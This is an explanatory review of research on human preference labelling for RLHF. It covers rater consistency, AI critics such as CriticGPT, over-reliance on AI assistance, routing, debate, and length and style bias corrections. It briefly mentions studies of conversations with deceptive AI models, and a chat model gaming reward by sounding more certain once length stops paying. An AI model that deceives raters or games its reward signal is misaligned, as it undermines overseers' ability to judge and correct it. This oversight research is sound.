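|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two raters prefer the same answer | 59% | 54% |
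| Dsouza and Kovatchev: kappa for that preference | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues: agreement among experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Zhao and colleagues: correlation between the rankings of two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Zhao and colleagues: high, medium and low paintings in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Zhao and colleagues: match between each expert and the group | 0.787 | 0.694 |

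One reason for the difference may be that each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons on each quality, but each expert rated it only once. A ranking based on 24 judgments should be steadier than one based on a single score, and a five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they equalised the number of judgments. The subject may also matter, because an expert can take in two paintings almost at a glance, while a rater comparing two answers has to read both and remember the first.

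Ratings were still useful in the painting study because comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting deserves a 5 or a 3. The researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as anchors. Scores from two methods of converting comparisons differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale with these anchors, and by 0.282 without them.

The students in the other study were also inconsistent with themselves. A student's ratings and comparisons led to the same verdict on 60% of pairs (κ = 0.50). That agreement is slightly higher than between two students using the same scale, which again suggests that who does the rating matters at least as much as the scale.

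### The same choice three days later

Another measure of reliability is whether the same person makes the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences between chatbot answers that did or didn't draw on the user's personal information. Participants judged answers to their own past questions, choosing "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer, or "about the same". Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices:

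| First verdict | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a lasting preference and expresses it with probability p on each occasion, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A 68% match rate corresponds to p = 0.8, so about one choice in five would go against the person's own lasting preference.

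The sample is small, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). Some of the changes may also have been from "slightly better" to "about the same", which hardly contradicts the first rating. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs with a preference. Excluding slight preferences makes the labels more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate, and removes the close calls.

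### Whether a scale reduces attention to surface features

The most direct test of surface features used AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers each of four open models preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, more wordy or more flattering without changing the facts. The judges' preference flipped about 35% of the time when they compared the answers and about 9% when they scored them separately.

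A judge could seem resistant to style simply because it gives most answers the same score. Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs in which both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right result. Absolute scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, and comparisons only 2% to 7%. They also tested answers that broke one or more of the instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but barely affected the scores. Scoring therefore seems to have helped these judges resist style while still distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

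These results may not apply to people. The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and newer models may behave differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev used small AI models as labellers in their own experiments and found that the models and the students disagreed about largely different items. The evaluability hypothesis also gives a reason to expect the opposite result in people, since it predicts that seeing answers side by side will help them notice attributes that are hard to judge alone.

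None of these studies shows that either scale makes human raters pay less attention to surface features. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers on either scale, but the answers averaged only about 50 words. They report in their abstract that raters scored dense answers higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons, yet one of their detailed examples shows the opposite pattern for density. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer about five percentage points more often than the first, and their ratings favoured it by a similar amount. Either the second answers were slightly better or both scales had the same bias. A confident tone can affect absolute scores too, since those that Hosking and colleagues collected rose with assertiveness.

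Researchers could settle this with an experiment using pairs of answers in which an expert has confirmed that the more fluent or assertive answer is worse. They would randomly assign raters to score the answers separately, score them side by side, or choose the better one. If choices were more accurate than separate scores but side-by-side scores were not, the form of the judgment would matter. If side-by-side scores were also more accurate, developers could keep the absolute scale and show raters two answers at once.

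## The case for AI-written critiques

A rater can't tell which dose is right by comparing the two dosing answers, but could in seconds if the fluent one came with the note "15 × 20 is 300, not 450". Supporters of critiques, texts that point out faults in an answer, think many bad labels happen because raters miss faults they would recognise once shown. Paying a second person to look for those faults is expensive, so developers have trained AI models, called critics, to do it.

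The case for AI-written critiques depends on faults being easier to check than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should only open files inside the folder "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. This looks fine on a quick reading, but the path of a different folder, "/safedir_private", starts with them too. Few hurried raters would think of this, but most programmers could confirm it within a minute of reading a critique that pointed it out.

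Other faults are as hard to check as they are to find. If a critique claims that an answer misreports a medical trial, the rater still has to find and read the trial. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, concede that critiques of a plan to address climate change might raise economic questions as difficult as the original one.

### How a critic learns, and what the rater sees

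Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic by imitation. The model summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. People wrote critiques of these summaries and judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. From this data, the model learned to write critiques and estimate how helpful each one was. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

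McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a later OpenAI critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where at least one bug was, they could tell which critiques had caught it. The reward model learned from these rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

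A critic also has to decide how much to criticise. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and a program chose the one with the highest value of:

reward + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.5 and covers two passages, and another has a reward of 1.0 and covers five. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.7 to 1.5. With λ = 0.3, the longer one scores higher, 2.5 to 2.1. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best preference labels.

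Saunders and colleagues showed raters up to eight critiques of a summary, ranked by how helpful the model estimated they were, and raters clicked on those they wanted to use. McAleese and colleagues instead filled in the contractor's review form with the critic's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. A rater who does nothing therefore accepts every critique in this design, but none in the first.

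### Faults found in summaries

To test their critic, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some summaries came from the model, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each kind, one rater worked alone and another saw the critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries then checked whether the raters had found the hidden flaw and whether the other faults they listed were real.

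| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Listed faults that the summary's author accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The gain on hidden flaws is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters don't seem to have accepted critiques indiscriminately, since the share of valid faults hardly changed. But even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Most of the additional faults were minor, and many were omissions.

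A list of minor faults could mislead a rater choosing between two answers, much as equal weights on a checklist do. A critic might correctly list three minor omissions in the plain dosing answer and a single error, the wrong dose, in the fluent answer. A rater who counted faults would then choose the fluent answer. Either the critique has to convey how serious each fault is, or the rater has to work it out.

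Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques with pairwise comparisons. With critiques written by people, a single rater's choices matched the majority of five unassisted raters more closely. With critiques written by the model, the improvement was small and could have been noise. But this test provides little evidence about the cases where critiques should help most, when most unassisted raters make the same error. If they overlook the wrong dose, a rater who notices it thanks to a critique counts as mistaken.

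A model may detect some faults that it can't put into words, and so leave them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose between two of its own summaries, once by its estimate of whether each had a flaw and once by how severe people judged its critiques to be. Using its estimates led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink as models got larger.

### Bugs found in code

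In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, even though the contractors were not obviously in a hurry. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each example. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

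Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. An earlier rater had already noticed the natural bugs, so that result can't show that a critic finds natural bugs people miss. The planted bugs are better evidence of this, although they resemble the examples CriticGPT was trained on. Contractors had checked most planted bugs against an AI critic to make sure it sometimes missed them, which should have made the test harder for CriticGPT.

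Choosing between critiques is also a preference judgment, with the same weaknesses that critiques are supposed to correct. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style can inflate how often a critique is preferred. They reduced this problem by showing contractors a description of the known bug, which also made the contractors agree with each other more often.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. When contractors worked from CriticGPT's comments, their critiques were about as comprehensive as its own and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they mostly filtered the AI's work. Filtering is useful if the critic finds most of the important bugs, but it doesn't help much with bugs the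 critic misses.

McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% figure covers only answers that it had flagged. If it flagged half the answers and the rest were fine, critiques would have lowered 12% of the ratings overall.

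Neither OpenAI team trained a chat model on labels from assisted raters. Saunders and colleagues suggested this as a next step. McAleese and colleagues called it the ideal test but found it too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They noted that this assumption could fail because critics may introduce consistent biases of their own into the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

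### How a shared critique can weaken a majority vote

Showing every rater the same critique can make their mistakes less independent. In the earlier example, nine raters were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, so their majority was right 90% of the time. Suppose they all see the same critique, which points towards the better answer on 80% of pairs, and each rater chooses correctly 90% of the time when the critique is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Individual accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35% = 79%, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 83%, because most raters make the same mistake on pairs with a bad critique.

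If unassisted raters share an error, such as preferring the more fluent answer, a good critique could correct the majority's judgment. A developer can limit the damage from bad critiques by leaving some raters unassisted or by giving different raters critiques from different models.

A very small peer-review trial shows what this loss of independence might look like. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who all worked from the same AI critique gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could easily be a coincidence, since the trial covered only one paper and the two groups had different reviewers, but a developer looking only at inter-rater agreement would count it as an improvement.

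### Testing which parts of an AI's work to show

Over-reliance means following an AI assistant when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. An average can hide this. Let p be the share of items on which the AI is right, q₁ the rater's accuracy on those items, and q₀ the rater's accuracy on the rest:

overall accuracy = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀

If the AI is usually right, a rater who copies it will have high overall accuracy even though q₀ is close to zero. That rater adds nothing, because the developer could have used the AI's verdict directly. A rater is most useful for correcting the AI's mistakes, so good assistance should raise q₁ without lowering q₀.

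Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured both in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their judgments supplied the gold labels. The researchers could then check every judgment against a fairly reliable standard, although the task wasn't preference rating.

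They also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority of several unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

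The researchers then ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's work, and one saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the groups:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
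| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. These effects mostly cancelled out, so the overall average barely reflects how strongly the AI influenced the raters. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong was not statistically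 significant.

Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the instructions explained that it could make mistakes and its output carried a warning to be careful. In another version, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of sentences right, but they still did much worse on sentences the AI got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdicts.

Showing raters the AI's quotations without its verdict came closest to the ideal. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This may be because raters had to reach their own conclusions. Another possible explanation is that the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so hiding the verdict removed the only misleading part.

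The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If no display had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this extreme. The gain on sentences the AI judged correctly is more convincing (p = 0.009). But when both groups could earn the bonus, the overall advantage of quotations fell to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

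### Sending people the items on which the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts with the raters'. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict otherwise. This is called routing, and its benefit depends on how many items go to people and how much better people are on them:

gain over the AI alone = share sent to raters × (raters' accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

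The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, so unassisted raters increased overall accuracy by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. In another experiment, raters who saw the quotations reached a majority accuracy of 84.5% on the same 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Routing made the raters useful even though the AI was more accurate overall, but it also kept them from seeing most of the AI's mistakes. About 125 of the sentences the AI got wrong had confidence scores above 62%, so no rater saw them. Even if raters had judged the 280 sentences sent to them perfectly, accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%. A confident AI mistake is especially dangerous if raters would also have found it convincing, and routing by confidence gives them no chance to catch it.

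The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so it may work less well on new ones. The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% is also weaker evidence that showing quotations helps than it seems. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the assisted ratings came later, and some of the assisted raters had already taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

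Pooling the assisted ratings helped considerably. Individual raters who saw the quotations were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. The raters evidently made different mistakes despite seeing the same quotations.

### When raters get better at the task

A third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters tested whether assistance still helped once raters had more practice. Individual raters without assistance were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams may explain the improvement, and some weaker raters may also have left the pool.

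Quotations no longer produced a detectable gain. The fullest assistance, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing still worked, but which assistance the raters had made little difference to the combined result, and the fullest kind made it slightly worse:

| Who judged the low-confidence sentences in the third wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
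|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters who saw quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters who saw all of this and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

A simple calculation shows why better raters lose more accuracy when they follow the AI. On these 280 sentences, the AI's verdict was right 60.5% of the time. A rater who is right 67.3% of the time and copies the AI on a random 30% of sentences loses about two percentage points. A rater who is right 74.1% of the time and copies just as often loses about four, which matches the drop the researchers found. Real raters don't copy at random, but they too lose more by following a weak assistant if they would have been more accurate alone.

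The apparent two-point gain from quotations in routing came from comparing raters who worked at different times. In the third wave's first two rows, which compare assisted and unassisted raters working at the same time, the difference was 0.2 points. A developer with a stable, trained team should therefore not assume that assistance will keep helping because it helped new raters.

### Studies from 2026

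Later studies found that raters also over-relied on newer models and other kinds of help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations with deceptive AI models and potentially unsafe plans for AI agents. They compared the majority judgment of three raters with and without help. One kind of help showed three possible answers with reasons, in random order so that raters couldn't tell which the AI favoured. The other split the task into smaller questions, and the AI suggested answers to the ones it was confident about.

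| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Change when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (from Claude Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (from Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Splitting the task raised overall accuracy but removed many of the corrections that make human raters valuable. Offering alternatives was worse. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, but this fell to about 7% when raters saw three answers. Raters seldom chose a correct alternative when the AI's favourite was wrong, doing so 11% of the time on the deception questions. All three answers came with a plausible reason, which may have made the right one hard to pick out.

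These comparisons lacked random assignment, so they can't establish that the assistance caused the differences. The two kinds of help also used different AI models. The AI that helped raters couldn't search the web, which probably contributed to a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions. The fall in corrections is large and appears with both kinds of help, but its exact size is uncertain.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less harm. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but only by 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. So raters benefited mostly from adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad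 ones.

Routing also worked less well than in the fact-checking study. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI verdicts. Rishub Jain was a lead author of all three studies, so the later two aren't independent work by sceptics. They do suggest that routing succeeded in fact-checking because the AI's confidence reliably tracked its accuracy.

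*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, was more encouraging. People with AI help generally did better than unassisted people or the AI alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from good recommendations outweighed the losses from bad ones. The reviewers checked cases one legal requirement at a time, which may have made AI mistakes easier to spot than they would be in a judgment about a whole answer. Similarly, a checklist item about the dose is easier to verify than an answer's overall quality.

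Measured over-reliance also depends on a study's gold labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) explains that errors in these labels can hide over-reliance. If the experts who made the labels missed the same tumour as the AI, a rater who spots it is marked wrong, and one who accepts the AI's reading is marked right. This problem would be worst for a developer who tests critiques against labels made with the same critic.

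### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A common reply to the evidence on over-reliance is that raters see the critique too early. If they commit to a judgment first, they have to read the answers themselves and can't simply adopt the AI's opinion. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing strategy. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as evidence that such strategies can reduce over-reliance. They also say that over-reliance is often a sensible trade-off for the rater, since checking takes effort and agreeing doesn't. Agreeing saves less effort when the rater has already judged the answers.

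Recording a rater's choice before showing the critiques also gives the developer more information. Suppose a rater first picks the better answer on 70 of 100 pairs, then reads the critiques, corrects 12 mistakes and changes 5 right choices to wrong ones. The final score of 77 looks like a clear success, but comparing the two sets of choices reveals the five pairs on which the critic misled the rater. The developer can also pool several raters' first choices, which the critic couldn't have influenced.

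Committing first has its own weakness if the first judgment is hasty. A rater who knows they will get a second chance may click on the fluent answer without much thought, then dismiss a correct critique to avoid admitting a mistake. The rereading that de Langis and colleagues recorded suggests that people already look for confirmation. Requiring a brief reason for the first choice would discourage careless clicks but might also make raters more attached to that choice.

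Buçinca and colleagues studied AI-assisted decisions, so their result may not carry over to preference labels for RLHF. The methods that Shi and colleagues say researchers should test next include having people judge before they see the AI's advice. They suggest trying this on answers where the AI is confident and wrong, which routing by confidence would never send to a rater.

### Showing two opposed arguments

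Another approach, called debate, gives the rater an AI argument for each side. A rater who sees only a case for the 450 mg answer may accept it, but a second AI arguing the other side has an incentive to point out the faulty multiplication. Proponents of debate hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helped when the AI models had information that the judge lacked, such as when they argued about a story the judge hadn't read. Judges gained little when they had the same information as the models, and further rounds of argument didn't improve the results.

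In the fact-checking experiment, showing raters two opposed fact-checks avoided over-reliance but didn't improve their accuracy. They were right on 64.9% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance. These raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained their model to argue for a given side. They showed its best output for each verdict, so one of the two fact-checks was often a weak argument for a verdict the model had reached in only a minority of its runs.

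Debate is harder to use for preference labels than for checking whether a sentence is accurate. When two sides disagree about a sentence's accuracy, at most one can be right. But two chat answers can each have real faults, and a capable AI could write a convincing case against either. If both cases are accurate, the rater still has to decide which faults matter more, and may judge by which argument reads better.

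## The case for correcting labels afterwards or using AI raters

All the changes so far require more from raters, and some create new errors, such as when raters follow a mistaken critique. Defenders of quick ratings would keep the task as it is and correct the labels afterwards. A one-click choice takes little effort, so a developer can collect many of them, then estimate any known bias and subtract it. A team of careful experts would struggle to produce as many ratings as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models from the site.

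Corrections also work on votes that people have already cast. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site found two biases in a new type of vote in May 2026. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena kept the votes and added a term for each bias to its statistical model.

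### Comparing answers with length held equal

The usual correction for length adds it to the Bradley-Terry model as a separate term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ·z), where z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

Here z is 0 when the answers are equally long and approaches 1 when A is much longer. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly people favour longer answers. The developer estimates γ and the rewards together, then sets z to 0 to estimate which answer would win if both were equally long.

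Suppose a developer compares chat model A, which tends to write short answers, with chat model B, which writes long ones. The votes fall into two groups of equal size:

| Length of A's answers | Length of B's answers | z | A's win rate | Log-odds of A winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 300 words | −0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 words | 300 words | −0.5 | 35% | −0.62 |

A wins only 42.5% of the time overall, which ranks it below B. The log-odds fall by 0.62 when z falls by 0.3, so γ = 0.62/0.3 ≈ 2.07. At equal length, the log-odds would be 0.2 × 2.07 ≈ 0.41, so A would win about 60% of the time and rank above B.

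None of these comparisons involved answers of equal length, so the 60% comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. The calculation also treats the whole drop from 50% to 35% as bias. If A's 200-word answers said when to call a doctor and its 100-word answers didn't, voters had good reason to prefer B more often when A's answers were shorter. The correction would then give A credit for advice it left out.

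Position is easier to correct for than length. If a site chooses at random which answer goes on the left, the left-hand answers are as good as the right-hand ones on average, so any advantage they have is bias. Length isn't assigned at random. It depends on the model that wrote the answer, so it may be related to quality.

### Style control on public leaderboards

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, with terms for length and three kinds of formatting. These are the coefficients, which LMSYS normalised so that they could be compared:

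| Terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of otherwise even comparisons. With all four terms included, Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

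The coefficient for lists more than triples when the model has no term for length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length. The length coefficient could be misleading in the same way if longer answers also contain more correct detail. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. It says it hopes to run randomised trials.

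Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answer length had a large effect on the company's own leaderboard. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, and it controls for loading time as well. With that control alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second to seventh. But the reasoning that causes the delay is meant to improve the answer, and Scale AI found that it helped on harder prompts, so this correction may also remove some credit for real quality.

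A correction that suits one task may not suit another. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it went back to uncorrected scores on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. The list of suspected biases has also grown. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models sounded more expressive.

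### Reward models that separate length from quality

A leaderboard only ranks models, but a reward model also guides training, so any remaining bias affects what the chat model learns to write. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several earlier remedies. Developers can balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the data, or penalise length directly. ODIN trains a reward model with one output for length and another for quality, then discards the length output before training the chat model. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this design brought the quality score's correlation with length close to zero while largely preserving its accuracy, and chat models trained with it gave better answers at the same length.

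A developer can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. One method in *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in mathematical reasoning, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the estimated average reward of answers of similar length. Suppose a 300-word answer has a reward of 2.0, and answers of about that length average 1.5. An 80-word answer has a reward of 1.2, and answers of about that length average 0.4. The corrected rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

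*Reward Bias Substitution* points out that this kind of correction assumes the true reward doesn't depend on length, but in many tasks it does. In the data *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used for a critic of maths solutions, long solutions were correct less often, so a good critic should give them lower scores on average. Only the part of the trend that correctness doesn't explain is bias. A developer can separate bias from the effect of correctness in maths because the answers can be checked, but most chat questions have no answer key.

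Published corrections have had mixed results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length after its correction, the lowest among the methods it compared. Chat models trained with the corrected rewards didn't lose reasoning ability or knowledge. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, but the figure can't show how much.

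In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction worsened the length correlation in one reward model, from 0.369 to 0.441. The correlation also rose in three other models. The researchers report no significant change in those three because the confidence intervals overlapped, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. A standard test would probably find one of the three increases, from 0.465 to 0.496, significant.

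A score designed to control for length can still depend on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which the same model's win rate on a length-controlled benchmark varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers. The instructions may also have changed the quality of the answers. The paper argues more broadly that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards others. For example, a chat model that can no longer earn reward by writing more might earn it by sounding more certain.

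### Removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters

A developer can also correct for particular raters. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns because it considers their votes arbitrary.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped. According to their abstract, average ratings also moved by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. But in the body of the paper, the 13-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of raters. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the average by only about 6.6 points.

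These changes show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. The consistent raters gave higher harm scores, possibly because strict raters look consistent whether or not they judge well. Someone who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can't give two similar prompts very different scores. To find out whether filtering helped, a researcher would need gold labels or a comparison of models trained on the filtered and unfiltered labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how filtering affects reward models.

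It is also hard to decide which raters to filter out. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it when recruiting. The typical rater in both datasets gave conflicting scores to a substantial share of similar prompts, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless people.

Weighting is less drastic than removing inconsistent raters because it keeps everyone's judgments but counts some less. Suppose a consistent rater gives a prompt a harm score of 80 and two inconsistent raters give it 40 and 30. The plain average is 50. Giving the inconsistent raters half weight raises it to (80 + 20 + 15)/2 = 57.5, while removing them raises it to 80. Ghafouri and colleagues favour weighting when a judgment depends partly on context but still carries some information. Neither method identifies raters who consistently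 apply the wrong criterion.

### Fast choices as a sign of strong preferences

How long a rater takes may also show how strongly they prefer one answer. This information costs almost nothing to collect. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold a. If r is the difference in value between the options, then:

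P(rater picks A) = σ(2ar) and average decision time = (a/r) · tanh(ar)

Dividing the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) by the average decision time gives r/a. With a = 1, raters pick A 98.2% of the time when r is 2 and 99.8% of the time when r is 3. Telling these rates apart would take a lot of votes, but the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 units, which is much easier to detect. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding decision times made it easier to identify the best option. The gain came from strong preferences, and the times added little for weak ones.

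Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turned this idea into a training loss for reward models:

loss = average of (Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the time it took, t is the predicted time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r is the estimate being trained. The term with r₀ keeps small errors in the predicted time from biasing the result. This loss outperformed the usual choice-only loss in experiments that included preferences between images.

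Inferring the strength of a preference from response time is harder with chat answers because raters spend most of that time reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to take in the options may depend on the text. A rater who takes four minutes may have a weak preference or may just be reading two long answers.

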